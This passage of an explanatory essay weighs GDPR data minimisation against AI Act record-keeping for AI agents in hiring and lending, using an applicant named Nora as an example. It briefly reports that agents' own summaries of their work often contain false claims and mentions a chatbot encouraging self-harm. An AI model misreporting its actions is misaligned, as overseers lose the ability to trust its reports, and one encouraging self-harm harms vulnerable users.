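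Combined figures can hide one careless reviewer among nine careful ones, and in a team of two each person can work out the other's rate. The bank can also add invented applications with known errors to the queue and record how many of the errors reviewers catch. This measures over-reliance directly and uses no real applicant's data. Secret tests would be unfair, but the bank can announce that there will be tests without revealing which files they are. Reviewers will probably be more alert once they know, which the bank wants, but the results may then understate over-reliance.

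### The case for keeping less and the case for keeping more

One privacy objection to logging is that data kept for safety can be used for other purposes. A hacker could steal the log, a manager could search it for a reason to dismiss someone, and the company could later decide to train a model on it. Rules against reuse work only if they are enforced, so it is safer not to collect the data at all. People often have no choice about being logged, and those whom companies monitor most closely, such as couriers, job applicants and lonely chatbot users, tend to be the least able to object.

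The accountability argument for keeping records is that companies benefit when they disappear. An employer with no log can give Nora any plausible reason for its decision, and she cannot prove it wrong. The agent's own summary cannot replace the log, because comparisons with logs have shown that such summaries often contain false claims. Data minimisation also gives companies a respectable excuse to destroy evidence against themselves. Without some data on who applied and who was rejected, nobody could discover that a tool rejects older applicants or recent immigrants more often.

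The arguments for accountability and for privacy are both strong, but they mostly concern different data. For accountability, the most valuable entries are the criteria, the inputs that affected the decision, the scores and the human's decision. The greatest danger to privacy comes from whole conversations, web pages, guesses about health, and profiles that track someone for months. The GDPR and the AI Act support each other wherever a company can keep the first kind of data and discard the second, as it can for much of an ordinary hiring or lending decision. The GDPR also strengthens the AI Act by letting Nora request her record and correct it.

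Logging still conflicts with data protection when the sensitive material is itself the evidence. The sentence about Nora's possible illness is one example. Another is a conversation in which a chatbot encouraged someone to harm himself, because his family could not prove what happened from a count of crisis referrals. Testing for discrimination against an ethnic group also requires data on ethnic origin. The omnibus settles the legal question for the company by permitting it to use such data, but applicants may not want to provide it.

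It helps to separate storing such material from reading it. The employer could encrypt Nora's full log and give the key to somebody outside the recruitment team, who would release it only if she complains or an authority asks. The system would record each time the log was opened, so that an auditor could see who had read it and why. A chatbot company could do the same with the conversation around a suicide alert. This would cost a large company little, but a small one may have nobody independent to hold the key and would then need an outside service.

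Deletion should follow a timetable that the company cannot adjust when a complaint arrives. In Nora's case, the employer might delete the web pages after four weeks and the rest of the CV after six months, then keep only coded scores. A complaint would pause deletion of her file. The omnibus also lets the European Commission's AI Office order companies it supervises to keep all data and documents it considers necessary for checking compliance. The Office may use information it collects with its investigative powers only for the purposes of the AI Act, so it could not pass on Nora's log for an unrelated investigation.

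Regulators already expect companies to consider data protection before launch. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the large technology companies in Europe, reviewed about 180 AI products, including agents, between 2021 and 2025. According to A&O Shearman's *Irish Supervisory Authority DPC Publishes AI Insights Report* (2026), data minimisation was among the issues the regulator raised most often, and it wants companies to document their design decisions in a data protection impact assessment, the GDPR's written analysis of risks. An employer could use that document to state what each field in the agent's log would help to explain, who may see it and when it will be deleted. If nobody can say what a field would help to explain, the log should not include it.
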